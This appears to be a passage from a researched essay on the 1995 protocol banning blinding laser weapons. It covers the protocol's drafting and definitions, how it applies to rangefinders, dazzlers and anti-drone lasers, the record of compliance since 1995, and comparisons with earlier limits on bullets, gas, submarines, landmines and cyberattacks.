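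At the late meeting of 3 October, delegates also added the phrase "including laser systems used against optical equipment" to this article, apparently to persuade certain delegations to accept Article 2. France had argued since January that the protocol should not restrict lasers that detect optical instruments, and the French president had told parliament that the country's forces also needed to neutralise sensors. Peters considers the addition a significant exemption for weapons that in fact target the eye.

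Whether this is right depends on the equipment. An electronic sight forms an image on a sensor, and the soldier looks at a display. A laser can destroy the sensor without reaching his eyes, and if it blinds someone else standing in the beam, that injury is plainly incidental. Binoculars have no sensor, so the laser can damage only the person holding them. Doswald-Beck therefore argues, and Peters agrees, that nobody can honestly call the injury incidental and that Article 3 does not excuse it.

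This is a convincing reading of Article 3, but it doesn't show which article forbids the attack. Articles 1 and 2 protect only unenhanced vision, and a soldier looking through binoculars has enhanced vision. A government could therefore claim that a laser designed to blind only people using binoculars falls outside the ban. That claim would be hard to make plausible for a real weapon, because a beam that can blind through binoculars at several kilometres can also blind the naked eye at several hundred metres. The government would at least have to take precautions under Article 2.

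Richard Jackson and Jason Hutchinson report in The Army Lawyer (2006), a US Army legal journal, that the secretary of defense later extended the American prohibition to lasers specifically designed to blind people with enhanced vision. The treaty's wording is still narrower. In November 1995 the European Parliament welcomed the protocol but regretted its "loopholes", including those for lasers that target optical systems.

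### Article 4: how much sight a person must lose

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, with no prospect of recovery. It sets the threshold at eyesight worse than 20/200 on the Snellen eye chart. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read a letter that a person with normal sight can read from 200 feet.

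Austria had suggested this figure, which came from the World Health Organization's category of blindness and low vision. The United States proposed 20/400, the organisation's threshold for blindness alone. The American figure would have protected fewer people, since a victim would have had to lose more sight to count as blind. But the Americans reasonably argued for having some figure, because lasers often leave people with part of their sight, and without a number, parties could dispute whether a particular injury counted.

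The ICRC brought Professor Marshall, a leading specialist in laser eye injuries, to Vienna to advise the delegates. He told them that the Snellen scale measures how blurred a person's vision is, and that the World Health Organization's definitions reflected its work on cataracts, which cloud the lens. A laser destroys parts of the retina instead. If it destroys the centre, as is very likely, the victim has no sharp vision left to measure. The scale also does not measure the field of vision, so a person could lose much of their peripheral vision and still read the chart. Marshall recommended a test based on what the injured person could no longer do. Sir John Wilson, who represented the UN Development Programme, agreed, and both suggested the phrase "permanent, seriously disabling and irreparable".

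A few delegations insisted on including a number in the definition to establish violations, and one added that its weapons designers needed it too. These delegations conceded that a number alone would mean nothing to non-specialists, so Article 4 also contains a description. Delegates knew the Snellen scale was unsuitable but kept it because no other measure was internationally recognized. They also said they might reconsider the definition later and take the field of vision into account.

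The threshold has a drawback, as the comment about weapons designers suggests. Governments can use it to identify violations, but engineers can also use it to work out how much damage a weapon may be designed to cause. Because Article 4 measures sight "using both eyes", a soldier who loses all sight in one eye but keeps good vision in the other is not blind under the protocol.

### What else the conference left out

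The protocol has no article on when it applies. Austria wanted it to apply "in all circumstances", including peacetime, and seven states agreed. The conference agreed to cover civil wars as well as wars between states, but it planned to copy the wording from the revised landmine protocol, and the landmine talks collapsed. The agreement therefore appears only in the committee's report. The United States promised in 1996 to observe the ban "at all times", and in 2001 the parties to the CCW amended the convention to cover civil wars, for states that accept the change.

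Austria's wording would also have applied to the police. This mattered in practice in 1995 because the manufacturer of the LCMS, the American rifle-mounted laser, had advertised it for drug raids and hostage crises as well as for war.

Austria proposed a consultation clause, but the committee ran out of time to consider it. The clause would have given governments an agreed way to question one another about suspicious devices, though it would not have created inspectors. The conference listed compliance, production and stockpiling among the subjects it might take up in future. Doswald-Beck thought in 1996 that none of this would be necessary if states kept following the protocol's general goal.

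### Four lasers under the same rules

The laser rangefinder on a tank is the easiest case under Article 1 because its designers did not intend it to blind anyone, but it is still dangerous. *Blinded by the Light* (McCall, 1997) quotes the US Army's 1981 operating manual for the M1 Abrams tank, which forbids crews ever to aim the rangefinder at people, gives it a hazardous range of 8,000 metres, and requires them to report any accidental use on people within that distance. Article 2 now requires this kind of training. Another precaution is to replace the device with an "eye-safe" model, which Canada, the United States and Norway were already developing. If a crew follows its instructions and still blinds someone while measuring a distance, Article 3 excuses the injury. If the crew deliberately aims at someone's eyes, Article 3 does not excuse it, but it is a breach only under the contested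 reading of Article 2.

A dazzler is harder to judge, because its purpose is to disrupt someone's sight. Doswald-Beck notes that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. In 2006 The Army Lawyer described the US Army's legal review of five green lasers for warning drivers who approached checkpoints. The lasers had outputs of 75 to 465 milliwatts and could dazzle people at 200 metres or more in daylight. They could also injure an unprotected eye in a quarter of a second at up to about 8 to 18 metres, depending on the model. For people using optical aids such as binoculars, the danger extended to between 56 and 120 metres.

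The Army's lawyers concluded that the devices were lawful because they were designed to have a temporary effect and normal use would not cause permanent blindness. The United States had not yet joined the protocol, but its own policy contained the same test. Article 2 matters more for a dazzler than for a rangefinder, since soldiers deliberately point a dazzler at faces and its safety depends on distance. Even a lawful dazzler could blind a driver ten metres away. The lawyers recommended that the Army calculate the longest safe exposure for each device at its intended ranges and brief the operators.

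The protocol's text does not clearly settle whether anti-optics lasers such as the LCMS are banned. The LCMS's stated purpose was to jam enemy equipment, so it would have been allowed under both the French and the British readings of "specifically designed". Under the adopted wording, its legality depends on whether blinding people was one of its functions. The Army's own 1994 legal review was evidence that it was, because the review had not ruled out using the laser that way, but the Army never conceded the point. Peters calls it disingenuous to rely on a weapon's official purpose when its function is to blind. Doswald-Beck was more hopeful, and took the LCMS's cancellation as a sign that governments were following the intent of the protocol instead of exploiting its wording.

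High-energy lasers that shoot down drones are far more powerful than dazzlers, but they raise fewer difficulties. Britain plans to put one, DragonFire, on Royal Navy ships by 2027, according to Jayaraman (2026). William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force legal officer, examines several in the Lieber Institute's *The Drone Threat, the Laser Response, and the Law* (2025). Israel's Iron Beam is in the 100-kilowatt class, about a million times as powerful as a 100-milliwatt dazzler. Boothby thinks such weapons are very unlikely to be designed to blind, because they work by burning through their target. They also usually fire upwards, away from people's eyes.

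Boothby still advises governments to consider how each system will be used under Article 2, and to test what the beam does to anything behind the drone, such as an airliner. He also discusses precautions such as temporary airspace limits and warnings to pilots. Article 3 would exempt the accidental blinding of a pilot from the ban. The protocol would not obviously stop an army from using such a laser to burn enemy soldiers to death, because it deals only with blinding. A government would have to judge that use under the general rule against superfluous injury.

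### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The same few sentences cover all four devices, although drone-killing lasers of this kind were not in service in 1995. Nobody in Vienna proposed defining the forbidden weapon by its technical characteristics, and the ICRC advised against it because agreeing on them would have taken too long. The physics would also have made it difficult. Lasers with wavelengths between roughly 400 and 1,400 nanometres are the most dangerous to the retina, and that range includes both the rangefinder on the M1 tank, at 1,064 nanometres, and Dazer, one of the American laser weapons, at 755. A wavelength limit that covered Dazer could easily have covered the rangefinder too, and manufacturers could have designed new weapons to fall just outside it.

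Older treaties used technical limits. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams, which anyone could check by weighing the projectile. The only number in Protocol IV describes the victim's eyesight, so new types of laser do not make that number obsolete.

A disadvantage of judging a laser by its intended use is that two identical devices may have different legal status. This rarely matters for a rangefinder, whose everyday use is obvious, but it matters a great deal for a laser that can disable both a gun sight and the gunner. The government that owns the device normally decides what its functions are, and because the protocol has no consultation clause, other parties have no set procedure for disputing that decision. Norinco's sales leaflet made the ZM-87 easy to judge. If the company had advertised it only as a weapon against sensors, other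 governments would have needed evidence such as test results or training manuals, which armies rarely publish.

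## Has the laser ban been obeyed?

No public evidence shows that any party to Protocol IV has used a laser built to blind people permanently. Supporters of the ban often say that no state has ever used such a weapon in war, which is harder to defend. The ICRC (2026), in a paper calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons, says only that the protocol outlawed blinding lasers "before their use became widespread".

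Nobody gathers the evidence systematically. The CCW's parties have agreed to report each year on their own compliance, but the ICRC's *Views and Recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference* (2021) urgently appeals to those that had not yet done so to submit their reports. The other evidence comes from government announcements, news reports and the occasional declassified document.

An incident breaches Article 1 only if the state responsible has joined the protocol and the laser was designed to blind permanently. It must normally also happen in an armed conflict. Most known cases fail at least one of these conditions, or nobody outside the armies involved can tell whether they meet them. A state can also breach Article 2 by neglecting precautions, but outsiders rarely learn what safety limits an army sets for its lasers, so almost all discussion of compliance concerns Article 1.

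### The weapons of 1995 and what came after

The clearest success is the American LCMS. The Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the programme on 5 October 1995 and announced a week later that it was over. (The article by Doswald-Beck dates this announcement to October 1996, which must be a misprint, since the article itself appeared in June of that year.)

There is less evidence about Norinco's ZM-87. Doswald-Beck wrote in 1996 of "indications" that the company had withdrawn it from the market, and knew of no similar programme still running in any other country. But some of the devices may already have left China. In 2003 American officials said that a laser on the North Korean side of the border had illuminated two Apache helicopters, and press reports identified it as a ZM-87. The crews were unhurt. North Korea has never joined the protocol, so it could not have breached it by using the device.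 China might have breached it by supplying the device, because Article 1 also bans transfers. But the protocol bound China only from May 1999, six months after it gave its consent, so an earlier sale would have been lawful. No breach has been proven, and settling the question would take a dated shipping record or a captured device with a late serial number.

China also kept making portable lasers. In December 2015 the Chinese military's newspaper published pictures of soldiers with several rifle-sized models. It called them blinding weapons and said they were also useful against night-vision equipment. The ban does not prohibit owning such devices, whatever their purpose. Using them in a war or transferring them would be illegal if permanent eye damage was one of their combat functions, and a training manual or test results would be better evidence of that than a newspaper caption.

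### Who has joined

The United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*, the French edition of the official treaty record, lists 111 parties, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. France and China joined in 1998, Britain and Russia in 1999, and the United States on 21 January 2009, more than 13 years after it helped to write the text. India, Pakistan, Israel and Ukraine are also parties. In 1995 Human Rights Watch named six countries besides the United States that had allegedly done some research on blinding lasers, and all six (Britain, China, France, Germany, Israel and Russia) have since joined.

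Several states with large armies have not joined Protocol IV, the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. *High Contracting Parties*, a list kept by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), shows that Iran, North Korea and Syria are outside the CCW. South Korea belongs to the convention but has not accepted Protocol IV. Egypt signed the convention in 1981 but never ratified it. Iran's absence is odd, since its delegates spoke in favor of a ban in 1994 and argued in Vienna for a strict reading of it. New members have become rare, and only Singapore and Trinidad and Tobago have joined since 2020.

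The ban may bind even states that have not joined the treaty. The ICRC regards it as customary law, which applies to every state because states generally follow it and accept it as law. In December 2017 the members of the International Criminal Court also adopted an amendment adding the use of blinding lasers to the court's list of war crimes. The amendment applies only to members that ratify it.

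### Lasers in war

The main challenge to the claim that nobody has used lasers to blind in war comes from the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. In June 1997 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wrote that Iraqi lasers had caused more than 4,000 documented eye casualties among Iranian soldiers. The passage is reproduced in *Laser blinding weapons*, a reference page on a laser safety website. The CIA thought the number was high enough to show that Iraq had used some of its lasers specifically to injure people. American military intelligence went less far, calling laser eye injuries in that war "highly probable".

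The passage does not explain how anyone arrived at the number. Iraq also used mustard gas, which injures eyes, and its tanks carried laser rangefinders, which can burn a retina accidentally. Eye examinations of Iranian veterans could separate the gas cases from the laser cases, because mustard gas mostly damages the front of the eye and a laser of this kind damages the back. Showing intent would require Iraqi orders or manuals. Until such evidence appears, the allegation remains unproven, but it is serious enough that it is not safe to say blinding lasers were "never used in war". Even if the allegation is true, Iraq did not breach the protocol, which did not exist at the time and which Iraq did not join until 2014.

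Britain took a laser to the Falklands war in 1982. Doswald-Beck calls the Laser Dazzle Sight the only blinding laser that any state had deployed, and says that Britain later gave it up. In January 1995 the defence secretary told the House of Commons that Britain had no plans for a laser designed to blind permanently, and that it had investigated temporary dazzle in 1983 and tested one system before dropping it. He did not mention the Falklands laser. In a January 1983 letter to the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, which the National Archives released in 2013, Defence Secretary Michael Heseltine said that Britain had rushed the laser to the fleet to dazzle Argentine pilots as they flew in low to attack. He said the fleet had not used it in action.

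The dazzle sight broke no rule. It was deployed in wartime 13 years before the ban but not fired, and its stated purpose was to dazzle people temporarily. The case matters more because it shows how long evidence about such weapons can stay hidden. The public waited three decades for the government to give a plain account of the weapon, even though the country had a free press and its parliament was asking about it. Comparable papers from the wars of the 2000s and 2010s are mostly still closed.

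The war in Ukraine is the largest since 1995 between two parties to the protocol. Russia joined in 1999 and Ukraine in 2003, so the whole text applies. Both sides are interested in lasers, but mainly for shooting down drones. In November 2026 an adviser to President Zelensky's office said that a Ukrainian laser called Blysk had destroyed a jet-powered Russian attack drone, the first time Ukraine had done this in combat (Cook, 2026, *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine*). The maker says the laser has a range of about a kilometre. The protocol permits the use of lasers to shoot down unmanned aircraft.

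No well-documented case of a soldier deliberately blinded by a laser has emerged from nearly five years of fighting in Ukraine. This is some evidence that Russia has obeyed the ban, because Ukraine has every reason to publicise Russian breaches and its doctors have treated enormous numbers of wounded. A few cases could easily have gone unnoticed, though, since a laser leaves no fragment to photograph and a soldier with a burned retina may not know what hit him. A cluster of patients with similar retinal burns and no other wounds would be strong evidence of a breach, and a captured device with its instructions would be stronger.

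### Lasers pointed at ships and aircraft

Most laser incidents reported in the news since 1995 happened in peacetime, and most of the later accusations are against China. The first well-known case was in April 1997, before the protocol was in force. A US Navy officer and a Canadian helicopter pilot reported eye injuries after flying past the Russian freighter Kapitan Man near the coast of Washington state. American investigators searched the ship, found no laser and could not establish where a beam had come from.

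In May 2018 the Pentagon accused China of pointing a military-grade laser at American aircraft from its base in Djibouti, and said that two airmen had suffered minor eye injuries. Australia said in February 2022 that a Chinese warship had aimed a laser at one of its patrol planes, and Germany said in July 2025 that China had aimed a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea. China disputed all three accounts.

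The case with the best public evidence comes from the Philippines. The Philippine coast guard released a photograph dated 6 February 2023 in which Chinese coast guard vessel 5205 appears to shine a green laser at the patrol ship BRP Malapascua. It said the beam temporarily blinded crew members, according to Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023). China replied that its crew had used a hand-held laser to measure distance and speed and had not aimed it at anyone.

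Both countries are parties to Protocol IV, but it probably did not apply, because they were not at war and the Vienna conference had left peacetime out. Thirteen governments have declared, in the United Nations record, that they will respect the protocol in peacetime or in all circumstances. They include Canada, Australia and Germany, each of which has had aircrew allegedly attacked with lasers. But a declaration binds only the government that makes it, and neither China nor Russia has made one.

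The source of the 1997 injuries is also unproven, and all of these incidents happened outside armed conflict. The Malapascua incident would therefore not be a breach even if the laser turned out to be a ZM-87. That finding would show that China had kept a weapon of the banned type and was prepared to point it at people, which governments would reasonably hold against it. Any injuries in these cases also seem to have been minor or temporary, which fits a crew trying to drive off an aircraft or ship better than one trying to blind people permanently.

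Fabricated reports are a newer difficulty. In late November 2026 a Facebook user posted that a Chinese navy ship had fired a laser at Filipino troops aboard the BRP Sierra Madre, a grounded ship that serves as an outpost, and blinded one soldier. Further posts claimed that the Chinese coast guard had used water cannon against a medical evacuation. VERA Files' *NO report of Chinese ship hitting BRP Sierra Madre personnel with laser* (2026) rated the story fake. All three posts were labelled as AI content, no news organisation had reported the events, and the Philippine coast guard spokesman, who regularly publicises Chinese harassment, had no report of them either. The story was plausible because of what happened in 2023. Such fabrications make it easier for a government to dismiss a true accusation as another invention.

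### Dazzlers in practice

Lasers that soldiers point at faces every day probably endanger eyes more than secret weapons do. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan used dazzlers to warn drivers approaching checkpoints, so that nervous soldiers would be less likely to shoot at them. The Army's lawyers had approved the devices on condition that operators knew the safe distances. According to press reports in 2009, American dazzlers still injured a number of American soldiers in Iraq, one of whom lost the sight of an eye.

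Those accidents did not breach Article 1, since the makers of the devices intended a temporary effect. Under Article 4, the loss of one eye does not count as permanent blindness if the other still sees well. The accidents do raise the question of whether the Army took all feasible precautions, as Article 2 requires. That article did not formally bind the United States until it joined the protocol in January 2009, partway through that period, but US policy committed it to much the same standard.

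There appears to be no public count of the Iraqi and Afghan drivers whom dazzlers injured. Military eye doctors would record an American soldier's burn, but a driver who turned round at a checkpoint had no obvious place to report one, so dazzling at checkpoints can only provisionally be called permitted use. A survey of eye clinics near the old checkpoints, or the release of the Army's incident reports, could show whether commanders enforced the distances.

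The devices have improved since. *Laser blinding weapons* records that in May 2018 the manufacturer B.E. Meyers announced that the US Marine Corps would buy 1,653 of its Glare Recoil dazzlers. Each contains a rangefinder and motion sensors, detects people or objects close to the beam, and adjusts its output to keep it safe for the eye. Article 2 requires "all feasible precautions", so once self-adjusting dazzlers are on the market, an army that issues fixed-power ones will find it harder to argue that it did everything feasible.

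In 2021, the ICRC named dazzlers and high-energy lasers as significant developments since the protocol took effect. It asked governments to share their rules for avoiding permanent blindness and to consider putting the protocol's implementation on the CCW's agenda for 2022.

### Do high-energy lasers strain the optics exception?

The exception in Article 3 for lasers "used against optical equipment" caused trouble in the 1990s because soldiers were often looking through the equipment, such as a gun sight or binoculars. A drone's operator watches a screen somewhere else, so a laser that ruins the drone's camera cannot reach his eyes. Drone defence therefore fits the exception better than most of the uses its drafters had in mind. Chapple's *Magic Bullet?* describes the spread of anti-drone lasers to several armed forces, with some caveats about their performance, but that spread does not in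 itself weaken the ban.

The ban comes under strain when a laser weapon is aimed at a vehicle with people in it. In late 2014, the US Navy declared a $40 million laser aboard the USS Ponce ready for combat, for use against aircraft and small boats. Its chief of naval research said the Navy would not aim it directly at people. Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* points out that this went beyond what the law requires, since Protocol IV does not prohibit killing enemy sailors with a laser.

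If a crew fires a high-energy laser at a helicopter's engine and the pilot loses his sight, the injury is incidental. But if the crew aims at the cockpit from a distance at which the beam cannot burn through metal but can still destroy a retina, the purpose of the shot is to blind. A manual instructing crews to do this would be good evidence that blinding was one of the weapon's combat functions, which Article 1 forbids. No such manual is known. But a high-energy laser can injure eyes far beyond the distance at which it can destroy anything, so every navy that buys one gains the ability to use it this way, whether or not it wants that ability. The exception for attacks on optical equipment would do little to excuse such a shot, since a cockpit window is not optical equipment.

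### How hard a test has the ban faced?

Armies left blinding lasers unused before any treaty banned them, as Britain did in the Falklands and the United States did in the Gulf War. If armies that had these weapons almost never used them before the 1995 ban, their not using them since is weak evidence that the ban made a difference.

There are two reasons not to dismiss the record altogether. First, Iraq may well have wanted to blind enemy soldiers in the 1980s, and if the CIA was right, it blinded them on a large scale, so there was probably some demand for blinding weapons. Second, the ICRC's experts expected the rich countries' monopoly to last 20 or 30 years, and feared that the technology would then spread and be used. That time has passed, and cheap lasers strong enough to damage eyes are on sale to the public, but no army is known to have made them a regular weapon against soldiers'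 sight.

The war in Ukraine seems to be the hardest test of the ban so far, because both armies are large, inventive and desperate for an advantage. But drones do much of the killing there, and a laser cannot blind their distant pilots. The ban would face a harder test in a war fought largely by infantry and tank crews looking through glass sights, if the losing side had a working laser designed to blind.

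## Why did the laser ban hold when other limits on weapons failed?

Many weapons limits that states adopted before the two world wars collapsed once the fighting started. The ban on blinding lasers has lasted three decades without a proven breach, although the treaty has no inspectors and many armies could build the weapon. Lawyers and arms control researchers have offered five main explanations: armies gave up little of value, the treaty drew a clear and narrow line, campaigners linked lasers to the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, governments feared that the weapon would spread, and states acted before any army relied on it.

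Most writers give more than one explanation, so they disagree mostly about how much each one counts. Watts (2015), a law professor and US Army Reserve lawyer, looks mainly at the weapon itself in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*. Watts identifies six traits that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military doctors can treat its wounds by their usual methods, how far it threatens to upset the existing order, and its notoriety with the public.

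*The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) lists eight traits that successful weapons bans tend to share. The weapon causes superfluous injury, strikes indiscriminately or has little military use, and other weapons can do the same job. The ban is clear and narrow, earlier law already covers something similar, the public cares, and enough states commit themselves, including those that make or use the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth group similar factors by whether states want a limit and whether a limit can work. States want one when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. A limit can work when everyone understands it, armies can obey it in combat, governments can tell whether others are obeying, and only a few countries need to take part.

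### Armies had little to lose

All three studies treat military value as the most important factor, or close to it. Watts distinguishes weapons that reach enemies nothing else can reach from weapons powerful enough to decide a war. Flamethrowers can send burning fuel round corners and into bunkers, and nuclear weapons helped end the war with Japan. States have resisted limits on both. The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons protects civilians but still lets armies burn enemy soldiers, despite long campaigns for a complete ban.

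A blinding laser has neither advantage. Its beam travels in a straight line, so a soldier who can aim it at an enemy can usually shoot him instead. Watts concedes that wind and gravity deflect bullets but not laser beams, but finds no target that only a laser can reach.

Crootof puts more weight on substitutes. States give up a weapon more willingly if they can achieve the same result by other means, and a dazzler can also temporarily stop a soldier from seeing. Most of the failed bans that Crootof examined covered weapons that were extremely effective and, at the time, the only way to achieve a particular result.

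Dazzlers were still experimental in 1995, so they probably help explain why the ban lasted more than why states agreed to it. They were also a poor substitute for blinding lasers in combat, because a dazzler's effect ends when the operator turns it off or the enemy looks away, whereas a blinded soldier can no longer fight. The practical substitute in 1995 was the rifle. Dazzlers later made the ban easier to keep by giving armies a lawful device for situations where they did not want to shoot.

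Hindsight can distort judgments of a weapon's military value, as it may have with expanding bullets. Crootof quotes a scholar who in 1928 called these bullets inefficient and concluded that the more useful a weapon is, the less states restrict it. But Scharre and Lamberth point out that police officers and hunters prefer expanding bullets because they stop the target more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit someone else. Armies have mostly gone without them anyway. If we judge a weapon useless because armies have renounced it, the claim that armies renounce only useless weapons becomes circular. The evidence that blinding lasers had little military value is better, because American commanders showed little interest in them before the ban.

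### A clear and narrow line

Scharre and Lamberth find it hard to say why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him. They attribute the ban's success partly to its narrow scope, which lets armies do almost everything they want with lasers.

In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), Crootof argues that clarity helps a ban in three ways. Governments know what they are giving up when they join the treaty, they are less likely to fund research into something plainly forbidden, and other states and campaigners can recognise and publicise violations. Crootof adds that the effects of blinding lasers were predictable and limited, even though no army was known to have used them in combat.

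The line is less clear for devices such as the LCMS, the American rifle-mounted laser. But the rule is short enough for any soldier or minister to remember, and few governments want to defend a weapon that others can describe as built to blind people. Scharre and Lamberth also think that preemptive bans work better when they refer to a weapon's purpose, because nobody can foresee the technical details of a weapon still in development.

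A narrow ban is easier to keep, but it also restricts states less. The treaty's long survival is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it would be if the treaty had banned all laser weapons, for example.

### Stigma, fear and early action

Campaigners in the early 1990s had no well-known battlefield victims of lasers to show, so the ICRC put men blinded by gas on its brochure. Earlier bans have often helped later ones in this way. Scharre and Lamberth trace the modern rules on gas to taboos on poison in Hindu texts more than two thousand years old, and think the ban on expanding bullets built on the earlier ban on exploding ones. They doubt the process is logical, since it is not obvious why dying of poison is worse than dying in many other ways allowed in war.

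Revulsion alone has often failed to stop the use of a weapon. Church councils condemned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, and artists painted demons carrying it, but European armies used it widely by the end of the twelfth century. Most governments and citizens in the 1930s also detested the bombing of cities, but that did not stop it.

The case against lasers may have rested more firmly on medicine than on the comparison with gas. Watts finds that states more readily restrict weapons whose wounds ordinary military medicine cannot treat effectively, such as barbed arrowheads or fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Surgeons know how to treat a bullet wound, but they could not restore a retina that a laser had destroyed. Crootof is more sceptical that arguments about suffering explain which bans succeed, because advocates of nearly every ban make them. However, an injury that alarms the public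 can attract campaigners who make a difference.

Fear that a weapon will spread has often led powerful states to propose bans, but the bans have rarely held. Watts calls such weapons disruptive and observes that they have nearly always reached the battlefield. Britain refused to join the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, then supported renewing it in 1907, when aircraft had begun to look like a threat to its naval supremacy. It proposed banning submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–1922, also without success. Fear can even speed up an arms race. Germany developed gas during the First World War partly because it believed that France already had gas shells. Mistaken American newspaper reports may have encouraged that belief.

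Fear of proliferation helps explain why Washington supported a laser ban, but not why the ban lasted. Fear that an enemy would respond in kind might explain that. Scharre and Lamberth think this fear is the main thing that restrains armies in wartime, and that a rule's legal status makes almost no difference. They cite informal restraint that worked, such as the American and Soviet decisions not to deploy neutron bombs, and binding treaties that armies ignored.

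The case for acting early comes partly from the other protocols to the CCW. Natalie Nunn, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that precise bans adopted early, on undetectable fragments and blinding lasers, shaped what engineers later developed. By contrast, the rules on landmines came after armies had built the weapon into their plans, so the rules were slow to negotiate and easy to reverse. Scharre and Lamberth agree that a state can more easily renounce a weapon that its army does not yet have and that no officers defend. But they add that a government may refuse to give up a weapon whose value it cannot yet judge, or may agree to a rule that later inventions make irrelevant. Watts calls the link between deployment and regulation tenuous, since states seldom deploy weapons that are obviously unlawful.

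### How other limits fared

These explanations are difficult to separate in the laser case, so it helps to look at weapons for which they point in different directions.

The ban on explosive bullets is the one most like the laser ban. In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded against hard surfaces, to destroy ammunition stores, and by 1867 it had a version that also exploded inside people. Russia offered to renounce the bullet if others did. Nineteen European states agreed at St Petersburg in 1868, but only for wars among themselves, a condition Britain wanted so it could still use such bullets in its colonies. Armies now routinely break the declaration's wording by firing tracer rounds and small grenades that weigh less than its 400-gram limit, but they have not made a practice of shooting people with bullets meant to explode in the body.

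The 1899 ban on expanding bullets extended the idea. Britain's delegate, Sir John Ardagh, opposed it, arguing that the bullets were necessary in colonial wars against men who kept advancing after two or three hits. Britain accepted the rule by 1907. Armies have largely observed it since, and even the United States, which never joined, uses expanding bullets only in a few situations such as hostage rescue.

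The same conference banned dropping projectiles from balloons for five years. Balloons were then too inaccurate to be of much use, but delegates expected better ones soon. By the time the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France and Germany had invested in aircraft. Neither ratified the renewal, nor did Japan or Russia. Crootof suggests that the text might have attracted more states if it had not also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", which included aeroplanes. According to Watts, the 1907 declaration is technically still in force. Germany bombed Liège from an airship in the opening weeks of the First World War, killing nine civilians.

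States tried to regulate submarines rather than ban them, by applying the rules that surface warships followed when they stopped merchant ships. Those rules required a warning and safe passage for the crew. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew. German submarines mostly obeyed at first in 1914. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles in February 1915, sank the liner Lusitania that May, and dropped all restrictions in January 1917. States restated the old rules in treaties of 1930 and 1936, but the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

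Poison gas is the most instructive case because the first ban failed and the second mostly held. The 1899 declaration covered only projectiles whose sole object was to spread gas. In April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine to the French lines. Germany replied to protests by pointing out that a canister was not a projectile. But it had already fired shells filled with chemical irritants, which had done little harm. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned all use of gas in war. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas and did not use it against one another on the battlefield.

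Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference between the use of gas in the First World War and the restraint in the Second mainly to experience. In 1915 generals hoped that gas would break the stalemate, but by 1939 they knew that troops with masks could survive it and that the enemy would retaliate in kind. Gas had killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than one per cent of the dead. The restraint did not protect people who could not retaliate. Japan used gas against China, Germany murdered people with it in the Holocaust, and Syria's government later used it against its own population.

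Landmines have been both restricted and banned. The CCW's 1980 protocol let armies lay mines near towns under certain conditions, such as marking the minefield, which many armies ignored. By the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbade anti-personnel mines altogether, and its parties have since removed or destroyed more than 53 million. But Russia, China and the United States stayed out, and mines are useful for slowing an invasion. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, for reasons connected with Russia's war in Ukraine. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, and those of Finland and Poland in early 2026. Lithuania had already left the treaty on cluster munitions in March 2025, becoming the first state to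 quit a humanitarian arms control treaty.

The last comparison is with a voluntary limit on cyberattacks. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure by cyber means in violation of international law. The experts did not settle which systems counted as critical. That December, the General Assembly asked all states to follow the report, and hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and others. An attacker could destroy a power station with a missile instead, but a missile strike is difficult to deny and usually starts a war.

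The table gives a rough comparison, and its entries are matters of judgement. Military value means how useful governments thought the weapon was when the rule was being tested.

| Rule | Military value | Substitute | Clarity | Timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Low | Rifles; later, dazzlers | High; complete ban | Before wide use | No proven breach |
| Explosive bullets (1868) | Low | Ordinary bullets | High at first; technology overtook the weight limit | Before wide use | Kept in spirit |
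| Expanding bullets (1899) | Moderate | Ordinary bullets | High; complete ban | Early, though Britain already had them | Largely kept |
| Bombing from balloons (1899) | Low, then high for aircraft | None for striking far behind the front | High, but temporary | Before wide use | Lapsed; renewal ignored |
| Gas shells (1899) | Unknown, with high hopes in 1915 | None that could break the stalemate | Loophole for canisters | Before wide use | Failed |
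| Poison gas (1925) | Limited against troops with masks | Explosives | High; complete ban on use | After mass use | Mostly kept between states able to retaliate |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships (1907–1936) | High | None for a weaker navy | Low; conditional rule | Partly before, partly after mass use | Failed twice |
| Landmine placement (1980) | High | Partial | Low; conditional rule | After mass use | Failed |
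| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Moderate, rising near Russia | Partial | High; complete ban, with details in the definition | After mass use | Large reductions, then withdrawals |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure (2015) | High | None that is as easy to deny | Low; voluntary norm | After first use | Breached within months |

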